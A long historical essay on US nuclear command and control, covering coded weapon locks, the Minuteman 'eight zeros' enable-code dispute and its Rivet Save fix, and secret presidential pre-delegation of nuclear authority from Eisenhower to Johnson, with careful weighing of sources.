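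The system's main security gain was in how crews change codes. Together with a modification to the B61 bomb, it lets a crew give a weapon a new code "in a fully encrypted manner". The code stays encrypted until it is inside the weapon, so the people doing the work never see it, whereas split knowledge only limited what each custodian could learn. The benefit applies only to weapons that can decrypt the new code. The system also makes everyone depend on Sandia's software, which was about 160,000 lines long.

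### Fitting a code into a message

A code is useful only if it arrives in time. Extremely low frequency radio can reach a submerged submarine, but Bellovin puts its speed at about one bit a minute. A twelve-digit code has a trillion possible values, so specifying one takes 40 bits, or yes-or-no choices, and sending it takes about 40 minutes. A 512-bit digital signature, a common size for a compact one, would take about 8.5 hours, not counting the order it authenticates.

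Bellovin gives this as a reason to doubt that launch orders carried digital signatures. The objection is strong for the slowest channel but weak for most others, because the same signature takes about ten seconds to send at 50 bits a second, roughly the speed of an old teletype.

A sender and receiver can authenticate even very short messages if they share a secret that they use only once. In a small example from Anderson, a commander sends one of two orders, A or B, as a number from 000 to 999. The commander and receiver agree in secret that even numbers mean A, odd numbers mean B, and every genuine message leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 337. The commander can then send 12 or 686 for A and 349 for B. An enemy who knows the scheme but not the secret has one chance in 337 of forging a message that the receiver will accept.

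Anderson also points out a flaw in the example. An enemy who intercepts the message 12 can add 337 and send 349, which leaves the same remainder but reverses the order. A scheme that is good at stopping invented messages can therefore fail to stop altered ones. A longer number and a better rule fix this and need far fewer than 512 bits, but unlike a signature, they can't stop the receiver from forging orders.

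### Did Kennedy's order lead to public-key cryptography?

Digital signatures are part of public-key cryptography, which uses linked pairs of keys. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976. In 1997 the British signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, disclosed that its staff had secretly worked out much the same methods in the early 1970s. Another claim is that the NSA developed public-key cryptography first, in the 1960s, because of Kennedy's Memorandum 160.

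The claim comes from people who might well have known. Bobby Inman, a former NSA director, said the agency had the technique a decade before Diffie and Hellman, but offered no proof. At a gathering in 1993, Jim Frazer, a retired senior NSA cryptographer, said the memorandum was the basis for the agency's invention. Gustavus Simmons, who had run part of Sandia's work on the locks, nodded in agreement.

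Bellovin and a colleague then obtained the declassified text. They found nothing in it about cryptography of this kind, but Bellovin noticed Wiesner's remark that the locks would "certainly deter" unauthorized use by troops. *Nuclear Weapons, Permissive Action Links, and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Peterson, 2013) reports a lecture in which Bellovin argued that this remark points to non-repudiation, meaning proof of who gave an order, which that person cannot later deny. Digital signatures provide such proof. He called the passage the likely "crucial seed" of NSA's discovery.

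The word "deter" is too little evidence for that conclusion. A lock deters troops by making an unauthorized attempt likely to fail, and the locks Wiesner was describing opened with a short number that contained no information about who had sent it. Minutes before Frazer spoke, Simmons himself had said that he learned of public-key cryptography from a magazine column. Bellovin found no hint that the locks used it and no need for them to. Codes of six or twelve digits are far too short for any known public-key system, and a prototype public-key lock built in the late 1980s never entered service. Anderson does write that American systems now use public-key methods to keep technicians from learning the master code. If so, that is a much later development, and it may concern the equipment that handles the codes more than the lock itself.

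NSA's historians do not support the claim either. Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, written for the agency's history center, credits the secret early work to three men at GCHQ. It cites an NSA memorandum of October 1976 that assessed the damage from Diffie and Hellman's publication and traced the mathematics to a British paper of 1974. If NSA had invented the technique itself ten years earlier, it would have had good reason to say so in the memorandum, though secrecy between departments could explain why it did not.

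A more modest version of the claim fits the evidence better. Memorandum 160 created thousands of locks that needed codes, and sending secret codes in readable form went against NSA practice. Bellovin wondered whether the problem of getting a key safely into a lock started the agency thinking about nonsecret encryption. NSA might also have contributed digital signatures, which the British inventors did not think of, according to Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*. This remains a guess based on one retired official's talk.

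### When the lock is open

The right code removes one obstacle to arming the weapon. After that, an ordinary lock does not limit where the weapon is used, when, or by whom. Category B and later locks can be closed again, but only by someone with access to the weapon or a working link to it.

On many strategic weapons, the lock inside the warhead is opened long before any order to fire. Technicians unlock the warheads for silo and submarine missiles before mounting them (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, *Right of Launch*, 2020). Weapons on B-1 bombers on nuclear alert were also unlocked before takeoff. These forces depend on a second set of codes that controls the missile or aircraft. The Department of Defense calls this the Positive Enable System for land-based missiles and the Code Enable System for weapons on bombers.

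Opening a lock early also makes accidents a greater concern. Engineers want the last safety switch to close as late as possible, ideally after the weapon has left for its target, while commanders want the coded lock to open as soon as a valid order arrives. Sandia therefore kept the safety devices separate from the coded locks, but this did not settle how crews would use them. When B61 bombs went on alert under old F-4 fighters in Europe, the aircraft could not send the safety signal in flight. A Sandia engineer wanted ground crews to send it when they entered the unlock code. The Air Force instead chose to bypass the safety switch when loading the bomb, which left the bomb on alert with one of its two main protections against accidental detonation disabled.

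Blair and colleagues are most concerned with the hours after a first, limited strike. A president who orders such a strike can release a selective code, which lets crews fire only certain missiles. But a missile might fail or a new target might appear, and the president might soon be in a helicopter with poor communications, so the president has reasons to release codes for follow-up strikes in advance. The president might even release the universal unlock code, which would free every land-based and submarine missile at once.

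From then on, the command centers could order further launches without the president, and a submarine crew that had lost contact could fire on its own. Land-based crews would still need two votes, but the code would no longer block a launch. The Department of Defense's 1996 manual requires positive control to continue unchanged in wartime. Rules and discipline might maintain that control, but the codes would not help, because the people they were meant to restrain would already have them.

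If the president decides to stop after crews have received the codes, the crews can put their keys away, but they still know the codes. The NSA then has to issue new ones, and couriers have to carry them and the associated equipment to every missile base and submarine. Blair and colleagues estimate that the change often takes a full day at a missile base. It takes longer for submarines, some of which need days or weeks to return to port.

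## The Minuteman enable code and the eight zeros

The Minuteman is a long-range missile that the United States has kept in underground silos since 1962. A coded lock controls the missile, separately from any lock in its warhead. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the 1970s and later a scholar of nuclear command, said that the code was eight zeros until 1977 and that every crew knew it. In 2014 the Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code. The dispute matters because it bears on whether a launch crew needed any secret that it did not already have.

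### Enabling, turning the keys and voting

The five crews of a Minuteman squadron sit in separate underground launch centers. To launch, a crew must first send an enable command, which makes the missiles ready to accept a separate launch command. Wiese's *The myth of the big red button* quotes an Air Force code controller who compares this first step to cocking a pistol. A decoder in the missile advances step by step as it receives the enable code and reaches its armed position only if the code is right. Crews test the decoder every day with a false code that stops it just short of that position, according to Mitch Cannon, a retired chief master sergeant who contributed to the University of Arkansas Press' *Missile Combat Crew Selection and Training* (2016).

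Next, the crew selects the war plan, and both officers turn their launch switches at the same time. The commander's switch needs a key, and the deputy has a cooperative switch at a separate console, according to Cannon's *Launch Control Equipment Building and Launch Control Center Walk-Through Description* (University of Arkansas Press, 2016). When no order is in force, the keys stay in a small red box with two combination locks, and each officer knows only one combination.

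Turning the switches together sends one launch vote to the missiles. A second center must also send a vote before they will fire. From then on the process is automatic and takes less than a minute. A crew that sees an unexpected vote can send an inhibit command to suspend the launch. As a backup, if most of the centers are destroyed in a war, a single surviving center can launch the missiles, as can officers aboard an airborne command post. In the original design, the single center had to wait six hours.

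The two switches guard against one rogue officer, and the two votes against one rogue crew. Four officers in two centers who agreed to launch would already have the keys. An enable code would stop them only if somebody kept it outside the launch centers.

### Fifty missiles at once

The first Minuteman design had no separate enable step, and crews could launch a squadron's fifty missiles only all at once. John Rubel, a senior research official at the Pentagon, wrote to the Air Force about the missile in November 1960 and later recalled his alarm that a mistake could launch an entire squadron. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defense, pursued the matter in 1961. That summer the Air Force convened a committee of scientists and engineers under James Fletcher, who later ran NASA. The committee delivered its findings that September in the US Air Force's *Report on Minuteman Flexibility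 and Safety Study Group* (1961).

About a thousand wires ran from each launch center into a network that joined all fifty missiles, and the committee likened the squadron to one big digital computer. Engineers had calculated extremely small probabilities of an accidental launch. The committee thought these figures had "very little meaning", because it was much more likely that the engineers had overlooked the worst way the system could fail. It also warned against treating people's actions as independent events, since hijackings and attacks on police officers tend to come in spurts.

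One weak point was a mechanical decoder in each silo, which checked an 18-bit code in the launch command. A wheel moved forward one step for each correct bit and went back to the start at the first wrong one. An 18-bit code has 262,144 possible values. If random electrical noise produced ten of them a second, it would produce the right one after about seven hours on average. The committee estimated that noise would probably trigger a launch in about 15 hours. Commands passed through other checks before reaching the decoder, so the noise would have had to arise after those checks, perhaps in a failing power supply. The committee proposed a pause of at least a minute after each wrong code, which would raise the seven-hour average to about six months.

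An intruder could find the code much more easily than noise could produce it by chance. Anyone able to detect how far the wheel had moved could work out the code one bit at a time, in at most 19 tries, which the committee compared to cracking a safe by listening for the tumblers. During maintenance, a person working alone could also get at the decoder, learn the launch codes and then generate both commands needed to fire the squadron.

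The inhibit command was a safeguard, but it also created a danger. If one center sent a launch command and another suspended it, the missiles would fire on one more launch command from a different center. They stayed in that condition until someone had visited every silo, and some launch centers might not know this had happened. The committee expected launch officers in such an emergency to be "quite trigger happy", and it noted that a single psychotic could then act effectively.

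The committee's main remedy was a separate enable system that would keep every missile disabled until an order came. In the strongest version it considered, an officer next to each silo would have controlled power to the igniter and the silo door with a switch. Staffing 600 silos around the clock would have doubled the missile's operating cost over five years. The committee settled for enable switches in the launch centers, on separate circuits from the launch command. It listed the switches' location in the same room as the launch officers as a remaining problem. It also wanted a simple wall between the two officers during a launch, so that one could not coerce the other.

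The Air Force adopted the enable switches. Minuteman I launch centers had a panel of ten toggle switches, one for each of the center's missiles. A steady tone on the line kept a missile safe, and the deputy began a launch by switching the tone off. The committee had called its proposed switch "fail-enabled", and the tone worked the same way, because a missile became ready to fire if an attack cut the line and stopped the tone. A crew could hold back particular missiles by leaving their switches alone, so a launch no longer had to involve all fifty. Cannon mentions no code in his description of this panel.

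Hazards remained after these changes. Blair (2015) quotes the 1962 crew manual on an alarm that meant the system had satisfied about half the conditions for launch. One more error or malfunction could start a countdown. Crews were to put the missile through a calibration routine that would hold it for about two hours and forty minutes. After that, according to Blair, they could only park a truck on the silo lid and hope it would fall in and crush the missile when the lid blew aside.

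### No known presidential order

Neither the White House order of 1962 nor the National Security Council order of March 1963 covered Minuteman, although in popular versions of the eight-zeros story the Air Force defied President Kennedy. In August 1963 Pentagon officials were still putting off a decision about Minuteman until they had considered a feasibility report, according to a catalog summary of the US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963). A later presidential order may exist, but Blair cites none in his defense of the story.

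McNamara told Blair that he had personally made sure the locks were installed on Minuteman, which would make them a defense secretary's decision. The August 1963 memorandum does not establish what he eventually asked for. An upgrade in the late 1960s and early 1970s replaced the toggle switches with a new enable panel, which had a place for a code by 1973.

The dates also rule out the 20 years claimed in the most widely shared version of the story, Gizmodo's *For 20 Years the Nuclear Launch Code at US Minuteman Silos Was* (2013). Minuteman had been in service for only fifteen years by 1977, and crews used toggle switches and a tone for the first few of those years. If crews relied on eight zeros, they probably did so for about a decade.

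The lock was also not a permissive action link, though many accounts call it one. Bellovin (2004) pointed out in *Re*, an email to a cryptography mailing list, that the lock would not have protected a warhead removed from its missile.

### Blair's documents and the Air Force's denial

Blair wrote in 2004 that the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the country's bombers and land-based missiles, had quietly set the locks to all zeros to get around them. He said crews had to check before a launch that nobody had accidentally dialed any other digit. The story spread widely in December 2013, and Congress asked the Pentagon for an explanation.

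The Air Force replied that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable or launch a MM [Minuteman] ICBM". It said that enabling and launching were separate processes and that the launch codes were not stored in the control centers, according to Commonplace Facts (2020), a blog that quotes part of the reply. Blair called the reply misleading at best, and in 2015 he answered it by quoting two operating manuals and an official history, with page numbers for each.

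The Air Force's manual as of June 1973 includes a picture of the enable panel, which has eight small wheels for entering a code. The wheels are all set to zero, and the instructions were to keep them at 00000000 "under normal conditions". To enable the missiles, a crew member turned a switch on the panel by 45 degrees. The launch checklist included this step but no step for entering a code.

By March 1978 the wheels' normal setting had changed to P7P7P7P7P7P7, and step 16A required the crew to insert an unlock code before turning the switch. Blair found no earlier reference to unlock codes in the manuals, which went back to 1962.

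On their own, the two manuals don't quite prove that anything changed. Their catalog numbers show that the 1973 manual was for the Minuteman II and the 1978 manual for the Minuteman III, so the two missiles might have had different panels. The number 16A is a hint in Blair's favor, because a letter after a number usually marks a step added to an existing list.

The official history is much stronger evidence. In August 1978, SAC's historians described a program called Rivet Save, in which SAC first had to end each launch center's "independent launch capability" by removing the enable code from the center. SAC would then install a remodeled panel that could enable the missiles only after the crew received an unlock code in the launch order.

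So when the Air Force told Congress that the codes were not stored in the launch centers, it was describing the system as it worked after Rivet Save. Before then, by SAC's account, the enable code was in the launch center. Blair complained that the Air Force had included a picture of the new panel in its reply and implied that crews had needed an outside code throughout the 1970s, without mentioning the 1977 change. If his description is fair, the reply misled Congress, even if the sentence about eight zeros was accurate.

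### The code itself, or a neutral setting?

Blair took the zeros to be the code, meaning that the missiles were set to accept 00000000 and would not have responded if a crew dialed anything else. This is the simplest explanation, and it matches his memory of his time on duty. He wrote that the crews knew turning the keys without the eight zeros would have no effect.

Another possibility is that the real code was stored inside the equipment and the zeros were a neutral setting that let it through. The wording of the documents fits this reading better. According to the 1973 manual, turning the switch made a "secure code" available to another panel for transmission. It would be odd to call eight zeros secure when they were printed in an unclassified manual. SAC's historians wrote of removing the code from the launch center, which fits taking out a stored value better than it fits no longer dialing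 zeros. The new panel also had a normal setting, the row of P7s, that was plainly not the unlock code.

Cannon's account of the seals supports the same conclusion. Whenever a new crew took over, its officers inspected tamper-evident seals on coded components, including the enable panel, and sealing the panel makes more sense if it contained something secret. But his account covers several decades of equipment, so the seals may date from after the change.

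The wheels might have worked like the split codes that banks use, in which two numbers add up to the secret. If the panel held the number 58203917 and added whatever the wheels showed, then with the wheels at zero it would send 58203917, and the missiles would accept it. If someone had knocked the last wheel to 4, the panel would send 58203921 and the missiles would ignore it, so crews would have had good reason to check for stray digits. This mechanism is a guess, but something like it would make both sides literally right, because the crews needed eight zeros on the panel and the code that reached the missiles was a different number.

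A stored code would also have protected against outsiders and accidents, though not against the crew. An intruder who dug up a cable could not forge an enable command without knowing the code, and random noise would be unlikely to produce one. The Fletcher Committee had worried about both dangers. If the code was meant to guard against them, SAC may never have disabled a lock at all. It may have wanted that protection while continuing to trust its launch officers.

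Under either reading, the crew needed no secret from outside, because the code was either a string of zeros that everyone knew or a value stored in the panel that a crew member released by turning a switch. Two crews acting together could have enabled and launched missiles with what they already had in their launch centers. Their orders forbade this without an authenticated message from higher command, but the equipment did not enforce that rule.

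Even so, one officer could not have started a nuclear war by dialing zeros. He would have needed a second officer to turn the other switch. He would also have needed a second crew to vote for the launch, unless the other launch centers were out of action. The other crews in the squadron might also have tried to suspend the launch.

### Motive and McNamara's reaction

The manuals and the SAC history show how the procedure changed but not why SAC had kept the code in the launch centers. Blair wrote that SAC worried far less about unauthorized launches than about safeguards that might interfere with a wartime order. This is plausible, since the Joint Chiefs had made the same objection to locks in Europe, and Bellovin wrote in 2004 that the zeros did not surprise him for that reason. But Blair quotes no SAC document that gives this motive. If the code was stored in the panel, there may have been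 no decision to defeat the lock, and so no motive for one.

According to Gizmodo, SAC resented McNamara and set the code to zeros almost as soon as he left office, but the article offers no evidence for the timing. That timing would fit McNamara's belief, as Blair reports it, that the locks were working while he was in charge. But Blair found no mention of unlock codes in the manuals before 1978, so crews probably did not need a code from outside in McNamara's time either.

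Blair is also the only source for McNamara's reaction. When Blair told him in 2004 that everyone had known the combination, McNamara reportedly said he was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged" and asked who had authorized it. He was in his late eighties, recalling decisions made about forty years earlier. The quotation is good evidence that he believed Minuteman had an effective lock against unauthorized launch, but not of how the panel worked, because he was responding to Blair's description of it. If he did believe this as secretary of defense, he was wrong about the weapons under his authority, whichever reading of the zeros is correct.

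### Letting one officer sleep

The new lock came with a plan, called Rivet Save, to save money on launch crews. In Minuteman's early years, both officers in a launch center had to stay awake, so two crews went out to each site and took turns, usually in 12-hour shifts, with one underground while the other rested above. Rivet Save let one officer sleep in the launch center while the other kept watch, and it shortened the tour of duty from 36 hours to 24. It reduced the number of crew members by a third, according to Nuclear Companion, a website about nuclear forces.

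The plan weakened the two-person rule because a sleeping officer can't watch a colleague. SAC's historians wrote that the new equipment was meant to prevent an unauthorized launch "while one crewmember slept". Once SAC removed the enable code from the launch center, an officer who was awake and alone could not enable the missiles, whatever he did with the keys. The change also prevented conspiracies between crews, which had been possible even when everyone was awake.

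Blair adds that crews had long been sleeping on duty and that the Air Force knowingly tolerated it. This too rests on his word, though he was in a position to know. If he is right, Minuteman relied for years on a rule that crews often broke, with no outside code as a backup. Rivet Save would then have made the missiles safer partly by forcing SAC to plan for crew members sleeping on duty, as they already did.

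*When your security is too secure* (Bellovin, 2025) instead says the Air Force began to use real codes because Blair "blew the whistle to Congress". Blair did publish an article in 1977 warning that someone could seize a missile site, and Bellovin wrote earlier that officials apparently reacted to it quickly. Outside pressure may have helped. But SAC's historians recorded the crew-sleep explanation at the time, and Blair gave the same explanation himself, though he had the most reason to claim credit.

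Missile crews still rest in turns, with at least one officer always awake, according to a US Department of Defense account of a recent shift. The codes no longer stay the same for years. Airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota change the launch codes for 150 Minuteman missiles every year, which takes about three weeks (Audit, 2017, *Deter and defend*).

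## Presidential authority given to commanders in advance

After the Strategic Air Command took the enable code out of its Minuteman launch centers, crews had to wait for a higher headquarters to send it. The generals at headquarters did not always have to wait for the president, because from the 1950s presidents secretly gave a few senior commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies, a practice called pre-delegation. The National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, made public the first documents confirming this in 1998.

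### From air defense to retaliation

Eisenhower first gave advance authority for air defense, where commanders would have little time to consult anyone and the weapons would explode in the sky near American territory. A policy paper of March 1956, which the website The President and the Bomb presents as *NSC 5602/1, Basic National Security Policy*, let the president decide what authorization to give "in advance". The next month Eisenhower approved the use of nuclear weapons, under specified conditions, against air attacks on the United States and its coastal air defense zones.

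The State and Defense departments then worked on a broader authorization. A February 1957 draft allowed a commander to use nuclear weapons if he could not get a decision from the president or judged that there was no time for one. He could not use them against a minor attack, and he had to limit their size and number to what was necessary and report to the president immediately afterwards. Even so, Wellerstein (2020), in *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)*, judged the conditions very broad because they covered hostile attacks almost anywhere.

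On May 15, 1957, two State Department officials advised Secretary of State John Foster Dulles to accept advance authority for the Strategic Air Command in case a nuclear attack cut it off from the president (Smith and Bowie, 1957, *Use of Nuclear Weapons*). Eisenhower approved the new authorization on May 22. It extended commanders' advance authority to cover attacks on the United States by sea, attacks on American forces abroad, and retaliation for a nuclear attack on the continental United States.

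The 1957 authorization did not immediately give commanders any new power. In September 1958, James Lay, executive secretary of the National Security Council, wrote in *Memorandum From Lay to Gray* that the authorization would take effect only when the Pentagon had written detailed instructions, the State Department had agreed to them and the president had approved them. That took until late 1959, and until then commanders had only the air defense authority of 1956.

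### Reading the instructions as a permission

*First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) reproduces the master text of the instructions, with revisions dated from January 1959 to May 1960 and some passages still censored. The Joint Chiefs of Staff turned this text into separate instructions for each commander. The least censored of these is the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*.

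The permission went to "Authorizing Commanders", who headed the largest American commands, including the Strategic Air Command and the forces in Europe and the Atlantic. The secretary of defense could also order retaliation after a nuclear attack on the United States if he could not reach the president or a successor (National Security Archive, 2001). The 1957 authorization allowed the Pentagon to extend the authority down to the commanders of numbered armies, fleets and air forces, but no further. In December 1958, Eisenhower insisted on approving each extension himself.

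Only a serious attack could trigger the permission. Lay quoted the 1958 draft, which defined an attack as a major assault that posed "an immediate and vital military threat" to the country or to major American forces. The later text gave examples, such as a submarine launching missiles at the United States or a major assault on an overseas area occupied by large American forces. An attack on forces overseas had to show an "evident intention of rendering them militarily ineffective".

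A commander could act when "the urgency of time and circumstances" clearly did not allow the president, or whoever was empowered to act for him, to decide the specific case. This test could be met even when the president was reachable by telephone, if the commander concluded that a decision would come too late. The test was stricter for retaliation after a nuclear attack on the United States, because immediate communication between the president and the responsible defense officials had to be impossible.

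The instructions required each commander to ensure that he did not assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". The Atlantic commander also had to arrange every possible means of communication in advance and try them all, according to the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*. He could "assume that an attack has occurred on the United States" only if he established that communications were impossible. Much of the surrounding text is still secret and may require other evidence. The public portion, however, could allow him to treat complete silence from Washington as evidence of an attack. That is hard to reconcile with Eisenhower's demand that a commander know "in fact" that a nuclear attack had taken place.

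Permission to fire from foreign soil was subject to any agreement with the host country. The European commander's version, the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Europe*, repeats this condition for both defending American forces and retaliating. The condition mattered in Britain, where using the bases required the prime minister's agreement. But a 1961 summary listed "no limitations" for West Germany, South Korea and Okinawa (Burr 2020, *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War*), so the condition restrained commanders least in some of the places where a war seemed most likely to start.

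The authority was "effective only until it is possible to communicate with the President" or his stand-in, after which the commander again had to ask for permission. Ending the authority could not undo actions he had already taken under it. The Atlantic commander had to warn the crews of his "manned retaliatory forces" that he might recall them before they reached their targets, which was possible with a bomber but not with a missile. No device withdrew the authority, so the commander also had to recognize for himself that contact had returned.

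### Torpedoes, gunboats and "giving license"

In December 1958 Eisenhower asked whether the instructions applied only if the enemy used nuclear weapons first. Gordon Gray, his national security adviser, told him they covered any attack, "nuclear or non-nuclear", that threatened to destroy American forces overseas, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*. If Soviet and allied armies overran American troops in West Germany with tanks and artillery, the European commander could therefore have ordered the first use of nuclear weapons himself.

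Eisenhower worried that if a submarine put two torpedoes into an aircraft carrier, the commander might suddenly decide that he had to destroy targets on land to protect the rest of his force. He also cited the USS *Panay*, an American gunboat that Japanese aircraft had sunk in China in 1937, as the sort of incident he did not want anyone to turn into a major war. His officials replied that the text set out only principles and that each commander's separate instructions would deal with such cases. Eisenhower kept the paper for further study instead of signing it.

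Earlier that year Lay had found other problems in the draft. It treated a single submarine trying to slip into a major American port as an attack, although the definition called for a major assault. It also let commanders assume that an unidentified submarine or aircraft taking part in an attack belonged to the Soviet Union, China or their allies. Lay asked whether it might belong to a Middle Eastern country. The draft also allowed commanders to strike all elements of an attacking force, even inside Soviet bloc territory. With long-range weapons, such a defense could amount to full retaliation.

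The drafters answered part of that last objection by restricting attacks on Soviet territory. By December 1958, a commander defending forces overseas could pursue the enemy into any other territory, but into the Soviet Union only if the United States itself had been attacked. Eisenhower noticed that the restriction did not mention China, and the deputy secretary of defense confirmed that it did not rule out attacks there.

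Eisenhower kept editing for another year and a half. In a letter of November 1959 to Thomas Gates, then deputy secretary of defense, he worried about wording that risked "giving license" to the Pentagon and the commanders. He asked to approve any supplementary guidance and wanted Gates to meet the commanders to make sure they agreed on the "letter and spirit" of the instructions. The surviving text still did not clearly distinguish conventional from nuclear attacks on forces overseas. Burr argues that this fitted Eisenhower's general approach, since NATO's plans at the time also relied on early use of nuclear weapons. Eisenhower seems to have objected more to using nuclear weapons in response to a small incident than in response to a large conventional attack.

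Eisenhower also limited who could read the instructions. At a meeting in June 1958, Dulles warned that they would leak to allied governments, which might then restrict the use of nuclear weapons or try to expel American forces. Eisenhower replied that only six or seven top commanders would read them, and that each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. This kept the secret so well that in 1976 a retired vice admiral, Gerald Miller, told Congress he seriously doubted Eisenhower had ever made such delegations. But the secrecy also meant that officers lower down could not check whether a superior who claimed emergency authority really had it, or whether it had expired.

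### Admiral Felt's Pacific command

The best-known account of how the authority spread comes from Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1959 and 1960 he was a RAND analyst on a team studying nuclear command in the Pacific. Admiral Harry Felt, who commanded American forces there, let the team visit every command post and talk to anyone.

According to Ellsberg, Felt had written authority from Eisenhower to use nuclear weapons if he could not reach Washington, and his headquarters in Hawaii lost contact with Washington for part of most days. Ships and bases in the western Pacific also regularly lost contact with Hawaii, so Felt passed similar authority down to his subordinates.

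Suppose ten subordinate commands each lose contact with Hawaii for one hour a day, at unrelated times. At any given moment, a particular command has about a 4 percent chance of being out of touch, but there is about a 35 percent chance that at least one of the ten is. The figures are invented, and bad radio conditions would often have cut off several commands together. Losing contact did not by itself permit an attack. But each further delegation added officers who might have to interpret an explosion or a false report without being able to ask anyone about it.

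Ellsberg described a major at Kunsan in South Korea, far below Felt's immediate subordinates in the chain of command. In 1960 the major had twelve planes, each carrying a 1.1-megaton bomb, and "felt he could order these planes into action" against Soviet and Chinese targets, according to The Press' *Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'* (1977), a New Zealand newspaper's report of a news conference.

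Ellsberg said publicly in 1977 that Eisenhower had delegated authority to use nuclear weapons and that Kennedy and Johnson had renewed the delegation. Documents released two decades later confirmed this. By 1968 the Pacific commander was among those with written instructions for using nuclear weapons in an emergency. The 1957 authorization also raised the possibility of extending the authority to numbered fleets, so a delegation from Felt to the commander of the Seventh Fleet is plausible.

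The evidence for the rest of Ellsberg's account is weaker. The commanders' instructions released in 1998 were for the strategic, Atlantic and European commands, not the Pacific. They are memoranda from the Joint Chiefs, whereas Ellsberg said he had seen an authorization in Eisenhower's handwriting. Nothing in the released instructions shows that Felt passed on the authority without asking the president, which would have broken a rule Eisenhower had insisted on. Ellsberg's original papers are lost, and he reconstructed the history from notes and memory for his book *The Doomsday Machine*, according to WhoWhatWhy's *Daniel Ellsberg on Nuclear War*.

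Ellsberg reported what the major believed he could do, which is not evidence that anyone had authorized him to do it. The newspaper's headline blurs this difference. But the major may well have been able to do it, since his bombs had no coded lock and his pilots were used to taking orders from him.

### Kennedy, Johnson and Furtherance

On the day before Kennedy's inauguration, Eisenhower and an aide showed him the book of advance authorizations. Less than two weeks later, Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned him that, under these instructions, a subordinate commander who faced substantial Russian military action and could not reach the president might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy left the instructions in place, which Burr attributes to his reluctance to overrule a major military decision by Eisenhower, who had commanded the D-Day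 landings. They stayed in force through the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Cuban missile crisis.

After the Cuban crisis, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara concluded that pre-delegation was "not in the US interest", according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). He feared that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and thought only the president should decide how to respond. Yet in March 1964 he recommended that President Johnson approve updated pre-delegation instructions. Censors have removed the one comment he attached to his recommendation, so it is unclear whether or why he had changed his mind.

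Johnson approved the updated instructions on March 26, 1964, on the understanding that they were basically the same as Eisenhower's. By then they had the code name Furtherance. Bundy later summarized them for Johnson in the White House's *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (1964).

| Emergency | What commanders could attack | Duty to contact the president |
|---|---|---|
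| Nuclear attack on the United States through air or space | Military targets in the air or at sea | None if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack |
| Imminent missile attack on the United States from the sea | Military targets in the air or at sea | None if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack |
| Retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States | The Soviet Union | Every effort |
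| Major assault on major US forces at sea or abroad | The hostile forces, but not the Soviet Union itself | Every effort "consistent with the preservation of his command" |

Bundy explained that Eisenhower had considered the decision "a very much less serious matter" when the weapons would hit only military forces. The last row is the most important because a commander whose army was about to collapse could cut short his attempts to reach the president, even if Washington and the president were unharmed.

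It was also unclear who could stand in for the president. Notes from a briefing on March 4, 1964, suggest that power would pass from the president to the vice president and then to Secretary of Defense McNamara. There was no vice president at the time, and by law the speaker of the House of Representatives came next. Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, thinks Johnson's advisers were following the military chain of command, which ran from the president to the secretary of defense. In an emergency, a commander might have found that the speaker and McNamara both believed they were in charge.

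None of this was public. When Barry Goldwater, Johnson's opponent in the 1964 election, raised the subject, Johnson denied that commanders had any such authority. Bundy advised him to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson never corrected the record.

In October 1968, at a meeting mostly about Vietnam, Defense Secretary Clark Clifford recommended three changes to Furtherance, according to the National Security Archive's *Notes of the President's Meeting* (1968). Clifford said the existing orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the United States came under attack. Because an attack might be small or accidental, he wanted commanders to be able to respond in a limited way and strike only one of the two countries. He also wanted them to answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. The third change split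 the instructions into two documents. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, called the revision essential and said of the old version, "This was dangerous." The military chiefs agreed, and Johnson signed the revision the next day.

The 1968 notes do not quite match Bundy's summary. Bundy described permission to attack the Soviet Union and did not mention China, while Clifford described an order to attack both. Officials may have changed the instructions in between, or Clifford may have been describing the war plan that a commander would have started. The full text of the instructions would settle this, but most of it is still secret. In either case, commanders could now spare whichever country had not attacked.

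The new instructions also set out how a commander's "personal authority" would pass to someone else if he was unavailable. President Nixon inherited them in 1969. Ellsberg had heard that Nixon renewed them with modifications, but no released document confirms this. Bruce Blair's research indicates that pre-delegation continued until at least the late 1980s. He later wrote that President Clinton and his defense secretary, William Perry, quietly rolled it back around 1993. But in 1998 the *Washington Post* quoted sources who said that some elements remained. Whether any of it survives today is not public.

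### Was it worth the risk?

The main argument for pre-delegation is that one attack on Washington should not be able to stop the country from retaliating. If only the president could order retaliation, an enemy would have a strong reason to target the president. The legal line of succession offers limited protection because most of the successors also work in Washington. Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, observed in 1981 that the successors, apart from the secretaries of state and defense, knew almost nothing about nuclear command. Military commanders know the plans and are harder to kill all at once because they are spread around the world.

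Written instructions might also restrain commanders. Officers in the early 1960s already expected aircraft commanders to attack on their own if headquarters disappeared, whatever the rules were. The National Security Archive argues that presidents used pre-delegation partly to prevent a wider war, because the instructions kept a commander defending forces in Europe from automatically striking the Soviet Union. This argument has some merit, but it holds only if the Soviet government would have noticed the restraint and responded in kind after nuclear weapons had hit its army.

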